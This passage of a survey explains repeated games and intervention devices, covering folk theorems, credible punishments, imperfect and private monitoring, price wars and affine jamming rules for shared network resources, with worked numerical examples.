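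3 ≥ 0.8 × [4(1 − δ) + 1·δ], which means δ ≥ 1/12.

A little patience can therefore make up for a lack of strength, and the reverse is also true.

Repetition also requires that the players not know which period is the last. If they know, both defect in that period whatever has happened before. They then have no reason to cooperate in the period before it, and so on back to the first. A device that acts in every period can sustain cooperation to the end. Park and van der Schaar add that users of mobile and vehicular networks may not stay together long enough for a long-term relationship, whereas a device can provide incentives for a changing population.

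### The folk theorem

Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the standard version with discounting. Average payoffs are feasible if the players could achieve them by some combination of action profiles. Suppose there are two players, or the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Then for any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minmax payoff, some subgame perfect equilibrium achieves them whenever δ is close enough to 1.

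In the prisoner's dilemma, patient players could, for example, take turns defecting and average about 2.25 each. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

Permanent reversion to an equilibrium of the stage game is the simplest punishment, but it can sustain only payoffs above those of that equilibrium. To sustain lower payoffs, players may have to punish in ways that hurt themselves. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, two players can each be mild or harsh. Both get 1 if both are mild and −1 if both are harsh. If only one is harsh, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. The minmax payoff is 0, so the theorem covers even an average payoff slightly above 0, which requires the players to be harsh almost half the time.

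Suppose one player is mild when both should be harsh, and the other then punishes by being harsh alone. The punisher loses more than the offender, so the punisher will go through with it only under threat of a longer punishment. Whoever has to impose that longer punishment must face a still stronger threat, and so on. The punishments could grow without limit if there were no discounting, but discounting makes distant punishments count for little, so the chain eventually breaks for any δ below 1.

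In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both punish each other after any deviation by being harsh for a fixed number of periods, then return to the original plan. A player who refuses to be harsh gains 1 for one period, but this restarts the punishment and delays the return.

With three or more players, there may be no action profile that holds everyone to their minmax payoff at once. The punishment then has three steps:

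1. If player j deviates, the others hold j to the minmax payoff for long enough to wipe out the gain.
2. Everyone then moves permanently to a plan that gives j slightly less than the original one and gives each of the others a small bonus compared with what they would get if they were the one being punished.
3. If anyone deviates during the punishment or afterwards, the procedure starts again with that player as the target.

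The bonus makes the punishers willing to punish even though punishing lowers their own payoffs while it lasts. The condition on dimensions ensures that the players can reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender.

Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which repetition cannot sustain every feasible payoff above the minmax. Three players each choose one of two actions, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. But however the three play, at least two of them choose the same action with probability at least 1/2 each, so the remaining player can match them both with probability at least 1/4. If w is the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium, this player can secure at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw. So w is at least 1/4 for every discount factor δ below 1, although the minmax payoff is 0. A device that could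 shut payoffs off would remove this obstacle, because no one would have to be rewarded for carrying out the punishment.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, weaken the condition on dimensions to require only that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that differ only in their zero point and scale. If two players' payoffs are equivalent, one cannot be rewarded for punishing the other. Abreu and colleagues also prove that their condition is necessary in games where no two players can be held down to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time.

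### The harshest credible punishment

The folk theorem applies to very patient players. For a given δ, it is hard to work out which punishments are credible, because future play can depend on the past in infinitely many ways. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that, if players use pure strategies, it is enough to specify the intended path of play and one punishment path for each player. Whenever player i deviates, even from a punishment, play switches to the start of i's punishment path.

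The best choice for this path is the subgame perfect equilibrium that gives player i the lowest payoff. Abreu proves that these worst equilibria exist and calls the collection of them an optimal penal code. If p_i is player i's average payoff in the worst one, the players can sustain a pure profile a* in every period exactly when

u_i(a*) ≥ (1 − δ) · u_i(a_i, a*₋ᵢ) + δ · p_i for every player i and every other action a_i.

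Park and van der Schaar point out that this is the counterpart of the test with extreme intervention rules. In both cases, if the harshest available punishment doesn't deter a deviation, no other punishment will.

An intervention device can punish with any action within its capability, provided that the manager has committed to the rule. In a repeated game, a punishment path must itself be an equilibrium, so how harsh it can be depends on the players' patience.

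The choice of punishment can matter a lot in the resource-sharing game. In the two-player version, where quality is 12 minus total use, each player gets 18 at (3,3) and 16 at the ordinary equilibrium (4,4). A player who deviates alone from (3,3) can get up to 20.25. Suppose each player can use at most 6, which rules out the equilibrium at (12,12).

If the players punish by returning to (4,4) forever, sustaining (3,3) requires a δ of at least 9/17, or about 0.53. A one-period punishment works at a lower δ. After any deviation, both players use 5 for one period, which gives each of them 10, and then return to (3,3). A player could get 12.25 during the punishment by using only 3.5, but this would restart it. Deviating gains a player 2.25 in both situations and lowers the next period's payoff from 18 to 10. The punishment therefore sustains (3,3) if 8δ ≥ 2.25, or δ is at least about 0.28.

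Abreu's result assumes that players choose their actions simultaneously in each period. Mailath, Nocke and White (2015) show in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* that the result can fail when a player can respond to a deviation within the period. In their example, player 1 first chooses L, M or R. L gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 a payoff of 11, while R gives each player 3. After M, player 2 can accommodate, which gives each player 6, or fight, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 5. In the next period they play a coordination game with three equilibria, which give each player 6, 4 or 2.

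To sustain L, the players must follow it with the equilibrium worth 6. If player 1 chooses M, player 2 has to fight, and will do so only if fighting leads to the equilibrium worth 4 and accommodating leads to the one worth 2. But R must lead to the equilibrium worth 2, because if it led to the one worth 4, player 1 would get a total of 7 from R and only 6 from L. The punishment therefore has to depend on which deviation player 1 chose. If a device did the fighting, nobody would need a reward for it, and the equilibrium worth 2 could follow every deviation.

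### Repetition and a device together

*Repeated Games With Intervention* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) combines repetition with an intervention device. The device and the players observe all actions at the end of each period. The device responds only in later periods, and its actions can only lower payoffs. A player's minmax payoff is now the lowest payoff that the device and the other players can impose together.

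A lower minmax payoff makes more outcomes sustainable. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition alone cannot sustain (C,D) in every period, because player 1 would get 0.5 but can always secure 1 by defecting. A device that cuts payoffs to 0 forever after a deviation lowers the minmax payoff to 0. Player 1 will then cooperate if 0.5 ≥ 1 − δ, so (C,D) is sustainable when δ is at least 1/2.

The device can also simplify the punishment. In the resource-sharing game with a maximum use of 6, both players could punish each other by using 6, which reduces quality to zero. But either could then get 9 by cutting back to 3, so the threat to do this forever isn't credible. If a device also uses 6, quality stays at zero even when one player cuts back, so neither gains by deviating from the punishment. Permanent punishment then sustains (3,3) for any δ of at least 1/9. Without the device, δ must be at least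 0.2 under any punishment, because each player can always get at least 9.

The speed of the device's response matters more here than its strength. A device that responds within the same period can sustain (3,3) with a capability of only about 0.51, even if the players have no patience.

Some devices can take over the punishment completely. For example, Xiao and colleagues describe a server that identifies the source of each packet and drops everything the deviator sends. The other users don't have to change their behaviour, so they need no reward.

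Xiao and colleagues also calculate how much patience is enough in games where users interfere so strongly that they do best by taking turns. They assume that the strongest joint punishment is an equilibrium of the stage game. For user j, let v_j be the target payoff, m_j the minmax payoff with the device, w_j the most that j can get by transmitting in someone else's turn, and M_j the highest payoff j can get in any period. With N users, the target is sustainable if δ is at least as large as both of these numbers:

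- the largest value of (w_j − v_j)/(w_j − m_j) among the users
- 2(N − 1) / [N − T + √((N − T)² + 4(N − 1)(T − S))], where T is the sum of w_j/M_j and S is the sum of m_j/M_j over all users.

The first expression has the same form as the thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma, where (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3 and (4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = 1/4. The second ensures that the users can take turns in an order that always leaves each of them enough future payoff to deter cheating. A stronger device lowers m_j and therefore both expressions. The bound is sufficient but may not be necessary, since Xiao and colleagues considered only one class of equilibria.

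They apply it to four users who send packets through a server with a capacity of 10. Each user and the device can send at a rate of up to 2.5, and two of the users value speed more than the others. If each user must get at least 7, the highest total payoff is 96.2, with three users getting 7 each and one of the two who value speed more getting the rest. The other of these two is the hardest to deter, because that user could get 78.1 by transmitting out of turn. Without the device, the other users can hold this user's payoff to 4.1, and δ must be at least about 0.96. With the device, they can hold it to 0, and a δ of 0.91 is enough. If δ is the chance that the relationship continues for another period, the relationship would be expected to last about 25 periods at the first value and 11 at the second.

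The device reduces the patience users need here but doesn't raise the total payoff. Xiao and colleagues find that it adds little to payoffs in this example if users are extremely patient, because minmax payoffs are already low without it. Most of the gain in total payoff comes from taking turns. If the users instead chose one fixed set of rates, even an ideal incentive scheme that gave each user at least 7 could achieve a total of only 64.4.

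### Who sees the deviation

These results assume that every player sees what every other player does. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players in a network who observe only their neighbours' actions. They can send their neighbours free messages, which may be lies. Benso proves a folk theorem for any network that stays connected when any one player is removed, provided that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax level has full dimension. Renault and Tomala had shown earlier that the result can fail for other networks.

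For example, if three players stand in a line, the players at the ends learn about each other only from the one in the middle. If the middle player reports that one end has deviated, the player at the other end cannot tell whether this is true. In a ring, news can travel in both directions, so no single player can block or falsify it everywhere. In Benso's model, players attach random numbers to their messages to expose lies, and they punish once everyone knows who deviated.

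A central device can work with much less communication. In the turn-taking scheme of Xiao and colleagues, only the user whose turn it is needs to watch for interference. That user reports any deviation to the device, which announces the punishment to everyone. The other users cannot gain by making false reports, because the device ignores their reports.

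## Can repetition replace the device when observation is noisy?

Players who see only a noisy signal of one another's actions can still make their later behaviour depend on it. Patient players can often sustain cooperation this way, but like a device, they may have to punish after a bad signal even when nobody deviated. More patience does not necessarily remove the resulting loss. That depends on whether the signal helps to distinguish one player's deviation from another's.

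### Promised payoffs in place of a rule

Suppose the two players of the prisoner's dilemma meet every period. After each period, both see the same good or bad signal, but neither sees what the other did. Economists call this public monitoring. The players' own payoffs must not let them infer more than they could from the signal. This condition can be met here if a cooperator gets 3.5 after a good signal and −1.5 after a bad one, while a defector gets 10 after a good signal and 0 after a bad one. The average payoffs then match the original table.

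A public strategy depends only on past public signals. In a perfect public equilibrium, the players use public strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every history of signals. van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, point out that a player loses nothing by using a public strategy when everyone else does.

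The standard way to analyse such equilibria comes from Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. It splits a player's average payoff into today's payoff and a promised future payoff that depends on today's signal. Let w_i(y) be the average payoff that player i can expect from the next period on after signal y. If the players choose a* today, then

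v_i = (1 − δ) · u_i(a*) + δ · Σ w_i(y) · ρ(y|a*), summed over all signals y.

Given the future payoffs promised for each signal, no player may gain by choosing another action today. The promises must also be credible, so after each signal, the promised payoffs must be the payoffs of some equilibrium.

One can avoid the apparent circularity of this last requirement by checking it for a whole set of payoffs at once. A bounded set is self-generating if the players can achieve every payoff combination in it by choosing actions today and promising payoffs from the same set. Every member of such a set is an equilibrium payoff, because the players can start from that member, observe the signal, move to the promised member, and repeat this forever. Abreu and colleagues also prove a "bang-bang" property, which means that players can sustain the best equilibria with extreme promises alone. In the prisoner's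 dilemma, for example, the players can respond to a bad signal either by carrying on as before or by switching to the worst equilibrium.

To compare promises with an intervention rule, define

z_i(y) = [δ/(1 − δ)] · [v_i − w_i(y)].

This is the future loss after signal y, measured in units of today's payoff. Substituting it into the equation for v_i gives

v_i = u_i(a*) − Σ z_i(y) · ρ(y|a*),

and the incentive constraint becomes the same inequality as for a device that subtracts z_i(y) from each player's payoff: a deviation must raise the expected fine by at least as much as the player gains from it. The literature on repeated games calls a profile enforceable if some promises satisfy this inequality. Enforceable therefore means the same as sustainable by a device that can fine each player separately and without limit, and the same test applies: no player may have a deviation that is both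 profitable and undetectable.

As with exact observation, however, the players can promise only payoffs that arise in some equilibrium. The largest possible fine is therefore δ/(1 − δ) times the gap between v_i and player i's worst equilibrium payoff. A reward, meaning a negative z_i(y), requires an equilibrium that gives player i more than v_i.

### Price wars

The best-known example is Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of a cartel. Firms choose how much to produce but see only the market price, which also depends on random demand. They restrict output as long as the price stays above a threshold. When the price falls below it, they produce more and earn less for several periods, then restrict output again. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes all of these price wars. The firms still carry them out because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

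In the prisoner's dilemma, deterring a defection from (C,C) again requires the fine after a bad signal to exceed the fine after a good one by at least 2. Let v be the highest payoff in any equilibrium that always treats the two players alike. The promise after a good signal can't exceed v, so the fine after a good signal can't be negative. The fine after a bad signal is therefore at least 2, and the players incur it 10% of the time even if both cooperate. This gives

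v ≤ 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8.

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, study this kind of loss. In general, if g is the gain from defecting and a bad signal is L times as likely after one defection as after none, the best payoff is

u(C,C) − g/(L − 1).

Here that is 3 − 1/(6 − 1) = 2.8. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only for whether the players can make the punishment harsh enough. The worst they can do is defect forever, which gives each player 1, so they need

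[δ/(1 − δ)] × (2.8 − 1) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 10/19, or about 0.53.

More patient players can punish less severely. At δ = 0.9, for instance, they need to switch to permanent defection after only 12% of bad signals, chosen by a public random draw. But their average payoff is still 2.8, because the milder punishment is just enough to deter deviation, and the fine needed for that is the same.

Price wars of fixed length can be less efficient. A one-period war is too short at any discount factor, and at δ = 0.9 a two-period war is harsher than necessary and lowers the payoff to 2.71.

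The shut-off device gives a slightly higher payoff, 2.857, because it acts on today's payoffs and so takes more from a lone defector than from a cooperating player. A future punishment takes the same amount from both, since their payoffs from tomorrow on do not depend on what they did today. For the same reason, a device that could shut payoffs off only from the next period on would reduce the patience required, to a δ of about 0.42, but would not raise the payoff above 2.8.

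Treating the players differently does not raise their average payoff either. If both cooperate today, their combined fine must be at least 4 higher after a bad signal than after a good one. Their total payoff is then at most 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5.6, again an average of 2.8 per player. If only one cooperates, the total is at most 4.5.

### Why slower reports can help

Pearce and colleagues show that a lower interest rate, shorter periods and faster reports are equivalent when observation is exact. Each makes cooperation easier by bringing punishment closer in time or making it count for more. When observation is noisy, a lower interest rate still helps, but once the rate is low, shorter periods and faster reports make cooperation harder.

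The prisoner's dilemma shows why slower reports can help. Suppose the players learn the signals only every second period, and punish only if both signals were bad. If both players cooperate in both periods, both signals are bad 1% of the time. One defection raises the probability to 6%, so the fine must be about 20 to deter it. The expected fine is still 0.2, but the players now incur it once every two periods instead of every period, so the loss per period falls by half.

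Pooling more periods reduces it further, but the fine grows tenfold with each additional one, so the players must be far more patient.

| Periods between reports | Payoff per player | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 0.9999 |

The players must not see the signals early. If the first of two signals is good, the punishment can no longer happen, and a player who learned this would defect in the second period. The jamming device with a fixed test phase has a similar weakness.

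### A partnership that patience cannot make efficient

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) presents a game in which even the best equilibrium stays well short of efficiency for every discount factor below 1. Two partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂. Their project succeeds with probability min(a₁ + a₂, 1), and they see only whether it succeeded. Partner i's payoff is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus q·a_i² for effort. We take q = 2.8.

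In a single period, each partner chooses an effort of 1/(2q), or about 0.18, and gets 0.268. It would be best for both to work twice as hard, which would give each 0.357. Each partner works too little because they ignore the benefit to the other.

Now suppose that failure leads to a future loss worth z to each partner. A little more effort raises the chance of success by the same amount, and success now brings a partner 1 and avoids the loss of z. Each therefore chooses an effort of (1 + z)/(2q), and as long as the two efforts do not add up to more than 1, each partner's payoff is

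3(1 + z)²/(4q) − z.

| Future loss after failure (z) | Effort per partner | Chance of failure | Payoff per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 64% | 0.268 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 29% | 0.071 |
| 1.8 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.300 |

A loss of 1 after each failure makes the partners choose the efficient effort, but they still fail 29% of the time, and the losses leave them worse off than with no incentives at all. In the best equilibrium, they work harder than is efficient, at an effort of 0.5 each. The project then never fails, so a failure would prove that somebody slacked, and the partners lose nothing by agreeing to punish it. They work at this level until the first failure and then return to the one-period equilibrium forever.

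This achieves only 36% of the possible improvement, however patient the partners are, as long as they discount the future at all. Without discounting, they can reach full efficiency, so the best payoff jumps at δ = 1.

Radner and colleagues contrast this with a repeated relationship between a principal and an agent, where patience does bring the outcome close to efficiency. If others can't observe a player exactly, that player must gain after good results as well as lose after bad ones, or the average payoff falls. When only the agent's behaviour is uncertain, the principal can provide these gains and absorb the losses. But when two partners are equally hard to observe and share one measure of success, both need to gain at the same time, which is impossible if the outcome is already efficient.

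### Moving payoff instead of destroying it

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows when patient players can avoid such losses. The signal must let them tell one player's deviations from another's. They can then respond to a bad signal by making one player worse off and another better off, rather than making everyone worse off.

Pairwise full rank is a sufficient condition. For two players and a target profile, there is one list of signal probabilities at the target and one after each deviation by either player alone. The condition holds if none of these lists is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. The prisoner's dilemma has three lists, so the condition requires at least three possible signals and fails at every profile when the signal is only good or bad. At (C,C), for example, the chance of a bad signal is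 0.6 whichever player defects, so two of the lists are identical.

Now suppose that bad signals come in two varieties, one of which points to player 1 and the other to player 2.

| Players' actions | Good | Points to player 1 | Points to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
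| Both defect | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The overall chance of a bad signal is the same as before, and the signal often points to the wrong player, but it has pairwise full rank. Suppose that whenever it points to one player, the present value of that player's future payoff falls by x and the other's rises by x. A defection makes the signal point to the defector 40 percentage points more often and to the other player 10 points more often, so the defector loses 0.3x on average. An x of 10/3 is enough to deter defection. If both players cooperate, each is equally likely to gain or lose x, so the expected loss is zero.

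The players can't transfer future payoffs quite as freely as money. No combination of actions gives one player more than 3 without reducing the other's payoff by more than the first player gains. But if they aim for slightly less than 3 each, they have some room to shift payoff in either direction. They need less room the more patient they are, because even a small change in average payoff then adds up to a lot over time. Their equilibrium payoffs can therefore come as close to 3 as desired, but only if δ is close enough to 1.

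The general proof uses the same idea for other targets. At each point on the edge of a set of payoffs, the players need to trade future payoff at a particular rate, such as two units of player 1's for one of player 2's. An *Erratum* to the 1994 paper gives a corrected proof that players can enforce an enforceable pure profile at any such rate involving more than one player's payoff, provided the signal separates every pair of players at that profile. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, under conditions on the signals that include this kind of separation.

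In *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, Hörner and Olszewski (2006) show that under full rank, players who remember only a limited number of past periods can achieve essentially the same payoffs as players who remember the whole history. They use this result to prove a version of the folk theorem for players whose signals are private but almost always agree.

Whether punishment destroys payoff or moves it also matters for devices. The next table compares the highest payoff per player at (C,C) under different kinds of punishment.

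| Punishment | Signal is only good or bad | Signal points to a player |
|---|---|---|
| Device shuts off both payoffs | 2.857 | 2.857 |
| Device can cancel each player's payoff separately | 2.857 | 2.909 |
| Players punish in later periods | 2.8 | Approaches 3 as δ approaches 1 |
| Device moves payoff from one player to the other | (C,C) not sustainable | 3 |

If a device can only destroy payoff, a signal of which player probably deviated improves the outcome little or not at all. A device that transfers payoff between players eliminates the loss without requiring them to be patient, but it needs a signal that distinguishes one player's deviation from another's. It must also be able to take 10/3 from a player, which is more than a cooperating player earns on average in a period.

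### Designers who report very little

Signals that identify deviators may be expensive or intrusive. Van der Schaar and colleagues study a designer who chooses what to measure and what to announce, and show that an announcement with only two possible values can be enough for full efficiency. Their result applies when it is best for players to use a resource one at a time.

Their simplest example changes the prisoner's dilemma so that taking turns defecting is better than mutual cooperation. Suppose a lone defector gets 8 and the other player gets 0, while mutual cooperation still gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. The players' total payoff is then highest, at 8, when exactly one of them defects in each period. When it is player 2's turn to defect, player 1 can gain 1 by defecting too, but this lowers the chance of a good signal from 0.4 to 0.1. To deter this, the players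 respond to a bad signal by giving player 1 fewer future turns to defect and player 2 more. This shifts payoff from player 1 to player 2 and keeps the total at 8.

This works with a binary signal because only player 1 can gain by deviating, so it is clear whom to punish. Player 2 benefits from a bad signal but can't make one more likely. Its only alternative to defecting is to cooperate, which lowers its payoff today by 5 and makes a good signal more likely. With more players, the one whose turn it is might be able to sabotage the signal, and efficiency then requires that the player lose more from sabotage than it gains from extra turns.

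With these numbers, the formula of van der Schaar and colleagues gives a threshold of δ = 0.69. Above it, the players can achieve any division of the 8 that gives each at least 1.33, and raising δ further does not add to these divisions. The folk theorem of 1994 guarantees a given payoff only for δ close enough to 1, without specifying how close. In the original prisoner's dilemma, taking turns would give only 2.25 per player, so the players do better with price wars, which give 2.8.

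A designer may also have reasons to reveal less than it knows. In another of their examples, several players compete for a prize, and the organiser sees who wins but not how hard anyone tried. Announcing only whether somebody won protects the winner's privacy, but the players must then respond to every suspected deviation in the same way. Announcing the winner's name lets the players punish someone who won out of turn, which may allow a wider range of outcomes.

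*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies the folk theorem to firms that agree to tell one another about security breaches. In one version, each of N firms gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L by disclosing. No firm discloses in a single period, even when (N − 1)G exceeds L and all would be better off if everyone disclosed. The proposed remedy is a rating system that publishes an imperfect assessment of each firm's reports. The rating system observes the firms, as a device would, but leaves the punishment to them.

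### When each player sees something different

With private monitoring, each player gets a separate signal and doesn't know what the others saw, which makes punishment much harder to coordinate. Suppose two players are each meant to cooperate until they see a bad signal and then defect, and the errors in their signals are independent. A player who sees a bad signal in the first round knows that the other cooperated, so the signal must be a false alarm. The other player has probably seen a good signal and plans to keep cooperating. Defecting would risk starting a conflict, so a patient player may prefer to ignore the signal. But if players ignore bad signals, they have no reason to cooperate.

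Players can get around this by randomising, so that a bad signal is evidence of a defection, or by being indifferent between punishing and not punishing. But if an equilibrium must work for all sufficiently patient players, as Cavounidis and colleagues require, the players of a prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals defect in every period.

Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves that without that requirement the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private monitoring, provided that each player has enough possible signals. The players need neither messages nor a public random draw. According to Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, the proof relies on long review phases and on players communicating implicitly through their actions. The proof shows that suitable strategies exist, but players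 seem unlikely to find them by themselves.

Communication offers a simpler solution. For firms in an information-sharing agreement without a rating system, Naghizadeh and Liu propose a platform on which each firm reports whether it believes the others are complying. An earlier folk theorem by Kandori and Matsushima then applies. A device that announces its own signal to everybody avoids the problem. In a packet-sharing example from van der Schaar and colleagues, a user who sends nothing experiences no delay and so can't tell whether others are overusing the server. Announcing publicly whether delays were high or low gives all users the same information.

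### Large groups

Each player's influence on a shared signal tends to shrink as the group grows. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this influence with differential privacy, a concept from computer science developed to protect people whose data appear in published statistics. A signal is differentially private with parameters ε and γ if one player's change of action can raise the probability of any event from p to at most e^ε p + γ.

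The effect on incentives follows almost directly. Scale the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1. A deviation can then change a player's expected future payoff by at most e^ε − 1 + γ, so future punishments can deter it only if today's gain is no more than

[δ/(1 − δ)] · (e^ε − 1 + γ).

If this number is small, the players must be close to an equilibrium of the one-period game in every period.

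For example, suppose the players learn the share of defectors after each period, plus Laplace noise with a scale of 5 percentage points. One player changes the share by 1/N, so ε = 20/N and γ = 0. At δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.18 with 1,000 players and 0.018 with 10,000. In the larger group, players will not give up even 2% of the payoff range for future cooperation. A device that observes only this statistic has the same problem, unless it can impose much larger punishments.

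Checking individuals can work better. Suppose that an inspector observes one randomly chosen player exactly in each period, and that a player caught defecting gets 1 instead of 3 forever. With N players, defecting gains 1 and leads to detection with probability 1/N, so cooperation requires

2δ/[(1 − δ)N] ≥ 1.

With 100 players, δ must be at least 0.98, and with 1,000 at least 0.998.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) studies this trade-off by comparing the discount rate with the monitoring system's channel capacity per player, which is the most information its signals can carry about each player's actions. If the discount rate is large relative to this capacity, players in any equilibrium act almost as if there were no future. If the discount rate is small relative to capacity and the system checks each player with the same probability in every period, a folk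 theorem holds. The conditions are much stricter when the players can use only collective rewards and punishments.

### Better evidence or more patience

Patience and precise monitoring can partly substitute for each other. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive a limit on the strength of incentives that depends on discounting, monitoring precision and how much the players' payoffs vary in equilibrium.

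A calculation for a single period shows why variation matters. To deter a deviation, the fines must differ between signals, so the players bear some risk even when they comply. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the expected increase in the fine after a deviation is at most

(standard deviation of the fine when players comply) × √χ²,

where χ² measures how different the signal probabilities are with and without the deviation:

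χ² = Σ [ρ(y|a_i, a*₋ᵢ) − ρ(y|a*)]² / ρ(y|a*), summed over all signals y.

With the good or bad signal, a defection from (C,C) has a χ² of 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78, whose square root is 1.67. A fine of 2 that players incur 10% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.6. The product of 1.67 and 0.6 is 1, exactly the gain from defecting. If the signal were less precise, the players would need fines that vary more, which would require future payoffs that vary more or more patient players.

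This is useful when discounting and precision change together. For example, players who act more often discount less between periods but also receive less information in each one. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that their limit is tight when both discounting and monitoring precision become very small, and they give a folk theorem that allows the two to vary together.

### Testing before punishing

Capitaine and colleagues ask whether players could accumulate statistical evidence before punishing, as auditors and anti-doping agencies already do. In their model, the players agree on a mixed profile and see one another's realised actions but not the probabilities behind them. They cooperate until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is complying, and then punish forever. With suitable tests, patient players can come close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, under equilibrium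 concepts that allow them to disregard very unlikely histories.

In one version, player 1 tests player 2's compliance continuously. Suppose each player should cooperate half the time. Player 1 can keep a score for player 2 that starts at 1, rises by 20% after each defection and falls by 20% after each cooperation, and punish if the score reaches 20. If player 2 complies, the expected score never changes, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a mistaken punishment is at most 5% over the whole infinite game. If player 2 always defects, the score reaches 20 after 17 periods. If player 2 defects 60% of the time, it typically takes around 150 periods.

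But a player who complies for a long time builds up credit. After 200 periods of compliance, the score is typically below 0.02, and player 2 can defect almost 40 times in a row before the score reaches 20. The continuous test therefore gives a Nash equilibrium only if we assume that players deviate in the same way in every period.

The second version divides the game into blocks of fixed length and tests each block separately, so credit from earlier blocks doesn't carry over. It deters any pattern of deviation and gives a subgame perfect equilibrium in the relaxed sense. However, it no longer limits the risk of a mistaken punishment over the whole game. If each block carried a 1% risk, for example, compliant players would have a 63% chance of triggering permanent punishment within 100 blocks.

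## What if players err, payoffs are unknown or the manager cannot commit?

Even a device that observes every action exactly can punish players who intended to comply, because people and machines sometimes do something other than what they intended, and the device observes only the action. How much harm an error causes depends on the rule.

### Slips

In the two-player shared-resource game, quality is 12 minus total use, and each player's payoff is 18 when both use the target amount of 3. Suppose the device is strong enough to reduce quality to zero and follows the extreme rule. If one player accidentally uses 3.01 or 2.99, the device reduces both payoffs to zero, because the rule punishes departures in either direction. But if both players err at once, the device does nothing.

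Park and van der Schaar propose affine rules as a gentler alternative. Under an affine rule, the device's response grows in proportion to the players' departures from the target:

f(a) = c₁(a₁ − a₁*) + … + c_N(a_N − a_N*),

with a minimum of zero and a maximum equal to the device's capability. The rate c_i is what player i would gain from a little more use, divided by what player i would lose from a little more intervention, both per unit and measured at the target. At (3,3) both numbers are 3, so the rate is 1 for each player and the rule is to intervene by total use minus 6.

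If one player uses 3 + e, the device adds another e, and quality falls from 6 to 6 − 2e. The player gets

(3 + e)(6 − 2e) = 18 − 2e².

Overuse therefore never raises a player's payoff, but a small mistake lowers it only slightly. The next table compares the rules after one player overuses by mistake. Each cell lists that player's payoff, then the other player's.

| Rule | Slip of 0.03 | Slip of 0.3 |
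|---|---|---|
| No device | 18.09, 17.91 | 18.81, 17.10 |
| Affine rule | 18.00, 17.82 | 17.82, 16.20 |
| Extreme rule, weakest device that can sustain (3,3) | 16.53, 16.37 | 17.11, 15.56 |
| Extreme rule, strongest device | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the affine rule, a slip of 10% lowers that player's payoff by only 1% but the other player's by 10%. These percentages stay the same with more players. The jamming rule of 2008 is also affine. When two users share a channel and should each transmit half the time, a slip of 10% under that rule lowers the payoff of the user who slips by 1% and the other user's by 19%. The third row shows another weakness of extreme rules. If the device is weak, a player who has already slipped a little does better to go further, because the punishment doesn't grow.

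A direct calculation shows that a device capability of about 0.51 is enough for the affine rule in this game, the same as for the extreme rule, although Park and van der Schaar's sufficient conditions call for a capability of 1. When no player errs, the manager also loses nothing by using the affine rule, because the device is idle at the target under both rules.

However, this calculation assumes that slips are rare. If players constantly overshoot and undershoot by small amounts, total use exceeds 6 only about half the time, so a player who deliberately uses a little more faces extra intervention only that often. Deterring this requires an intervention rate of about 2 instead of 1, so each upward slip lowers payoffs more.

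### Rules that work without knowing valuations

Unlike pricing, jamming doesn't require the manager to know how much users value speed. Park and van der Schaar show that this holds for both the extreme and the affine jamming rules. Each rule sustains the same targets for every utility function that increases with the data rate, because a Nash equilibrium depends only on how each player ranks the available outcomes.

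A price based on a wrong estimate can miss the target by a wide margin. For example, suppose two users share a channel and one transmits half the time, so the other gets a rate of a/2 by transmitting with probability a. If this second user's satisfaction is w times the square root of the rate and the manager charges p per unit of data, the user chooses a rate of (w/2p)². A manager who believes w is 1 and wants the user to transmit half the time will set a price of 1. At that price, a user with a w of 1.2 transmits 72% of the time and one with a w of 0.8 transmits 32% of the time, whereas jamming would keep either at 50%.

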